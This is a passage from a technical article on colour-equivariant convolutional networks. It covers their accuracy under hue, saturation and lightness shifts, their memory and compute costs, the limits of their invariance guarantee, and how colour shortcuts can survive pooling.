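Saturation varies unevenly between the hospitals, and building saturation steps into the network more than halved the errors. Building in all three coordinates worked less well than saturation alone, because the extra steps left room for fewer filters. A designer therefore needs to know which kind of colour change to expect. The comparison did not include a network trained with colour jitter, so it does not show whether that simpler method would have worked as well.

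On photographs in their original colours, the four-step hue network reduced the error rate on fine-grained tasks, from 31.5% to 27.4% for pet breeds and from 25.4% to 20.4% for car models. It was slightly worse than the ordinary network on CIFAR-100 and STL-10, whose classes differ more in shape.

The pet photographs also show how clipping limits the guarantee. When the researchers lowered every saturation by 0.5, the circular saturation network's error rate rose from 35.5% to 48.7%. A full guarantee would have kept it unchanged, but this shift removes all colour from every pixel with a saturation below 0.5, and no network can recover it. The error rate was 57.9% for the ordinary network and 41.4% for one trained with Planckian jitter, which imitates natural changes in the colour of light. A circular network with steps for both hue and saturation had the lowest error rate, 38.9%.

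The evidence on lightness is less consistent. When photographs of toys were taken under dimmer lights than in training, the circular network with three steps misclassified 14.4% of them, compared with 37.7% for an ordinary network. The 2026 paper reports an error rate of 34.8% for the clipped design on this test, but the 2024 paper reports 18.5%. Under brighter lights, the 2024 paper reports 25.1% for the clipped design, which is better than the circular network's 31.5%. How much the circular network improved on the clipped design here therefore depends on which paper's figures are right.

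### Costs in parameters and computing

Extra steps multiply the number of feature maps, and the filters in later layers need weights for each step. Researchers usually use fewer filters to keep the total number of parameters constant. Lengyel and colleagues' three-step ResNet-18 has 11.8 million parameters, about as many as the ordinary version, but needs 10.3 billion multiplications per image, compared with 3.6 billion for the ordinary version. Limiting the equivariant layers to the first stage reduces this to 5.7 billion.

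Combining coordinates is far more expensive. These figures are for training hypertoroidal versions of a ResNet-18:

| Steps built in | Combinations | Memory | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,030 MiB | 19.4 |
| Four for hue | 4 | 2,739 MiB | 11.3 |
| Four each for hue and saturation | 16 | 9,480 MiB | 5.2 |
| Four each for hue, saturation and lightness | 64 | 32,842 MiB | 1.6 |

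The full version needs about 32 times the memory and trains at a twelfth of the speed. More hue steps can also reduce accuracy. On digits in unseen hues, accuracy peaked at 98.0% with four steps and fell to 90.8% with 20, because so few filters remained.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers uniform shifts of hue, saturation or lightness by the steps built into the network, as long as no value is clipped. A tester can check this by recolouring the test images with one of these shifts. If the network ends with pooling, its predictions should stay the same and the difference matrix should contain only zeros. The predictions may still be wrong, because any mistakes on the original images also stay the same.

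The number of steps matters as much as the design. Red, green and blue are 120° apart in hue, so a three-step network with pooling, trained only on green digits, would give a red digit the same label as its green version. A four-step network might not, because none of its steps turns green into red. Neither network is guaranteed to do so for the banded digits, because their colours do not all turn by the same angle.

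The guarantee also does not cover swapping one colour map for another. On a scale from 10 to 35 °C, changing from viridis to jet turns the hue for 15 °C by about 15° and the hue for 25 °C by about 90°, so no single rotation can produce the change. The swap also changes the order of the temperatures by luminance. Even reversing a grey colour map is not a uniform shift, because it makes dark values light and light values dark. An equivariant network might still classify images correctly in a new colour map, but the experiments on shapes, tissue and photographs did not test this.

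### Why a colour shortcut can survive

An equivariant network encodes colour in the order of its feature maps, so it can still learn a colour shortcut if its last layers use that order. When Lengyel and colleagues removed the final pooling from one of their networks, it responded to hue shifts just like an ordinary network.

Keeping the order is useful when colour is part of the label. In another of their experiments, networks had to classify images by both digit and colour, with only 1,514 training images and some combinations much rarer than others. The equivariant network without pooling was 91% accurate, compared with 72% for an ordinary one. With pooling, it was 29% accurate, close to the 33% expected from a network that identifies every digit correctly but guesses among three colours. A network that can distinguish colours in this way could also use colour as a shortcut.

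Pooling removes only the hue differences that are multiples of the network's built-in step. In Colored MNIST, red usually goes with one label and green with the other. A three-step network makes the same set of copies from a red digit as from a green one, so pooling removes the colour difference. In a four-step network, the copies of a red digit have hues of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and those of a green digit have hues of 30°, 120°, 210° and 300°. The sets share no hue, so the network can still distinguish red from green after pooling and learn to predict the label from colour.

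A fully hue-invariant network can also use differences between hues within one image, because turning every hue by the same angle does not change the angle between an object's hue and its background's. If hearts always appeared on a background of the opposite hue and squares on one of a similar hue, the network could learn to use that contrast instead of the shape.
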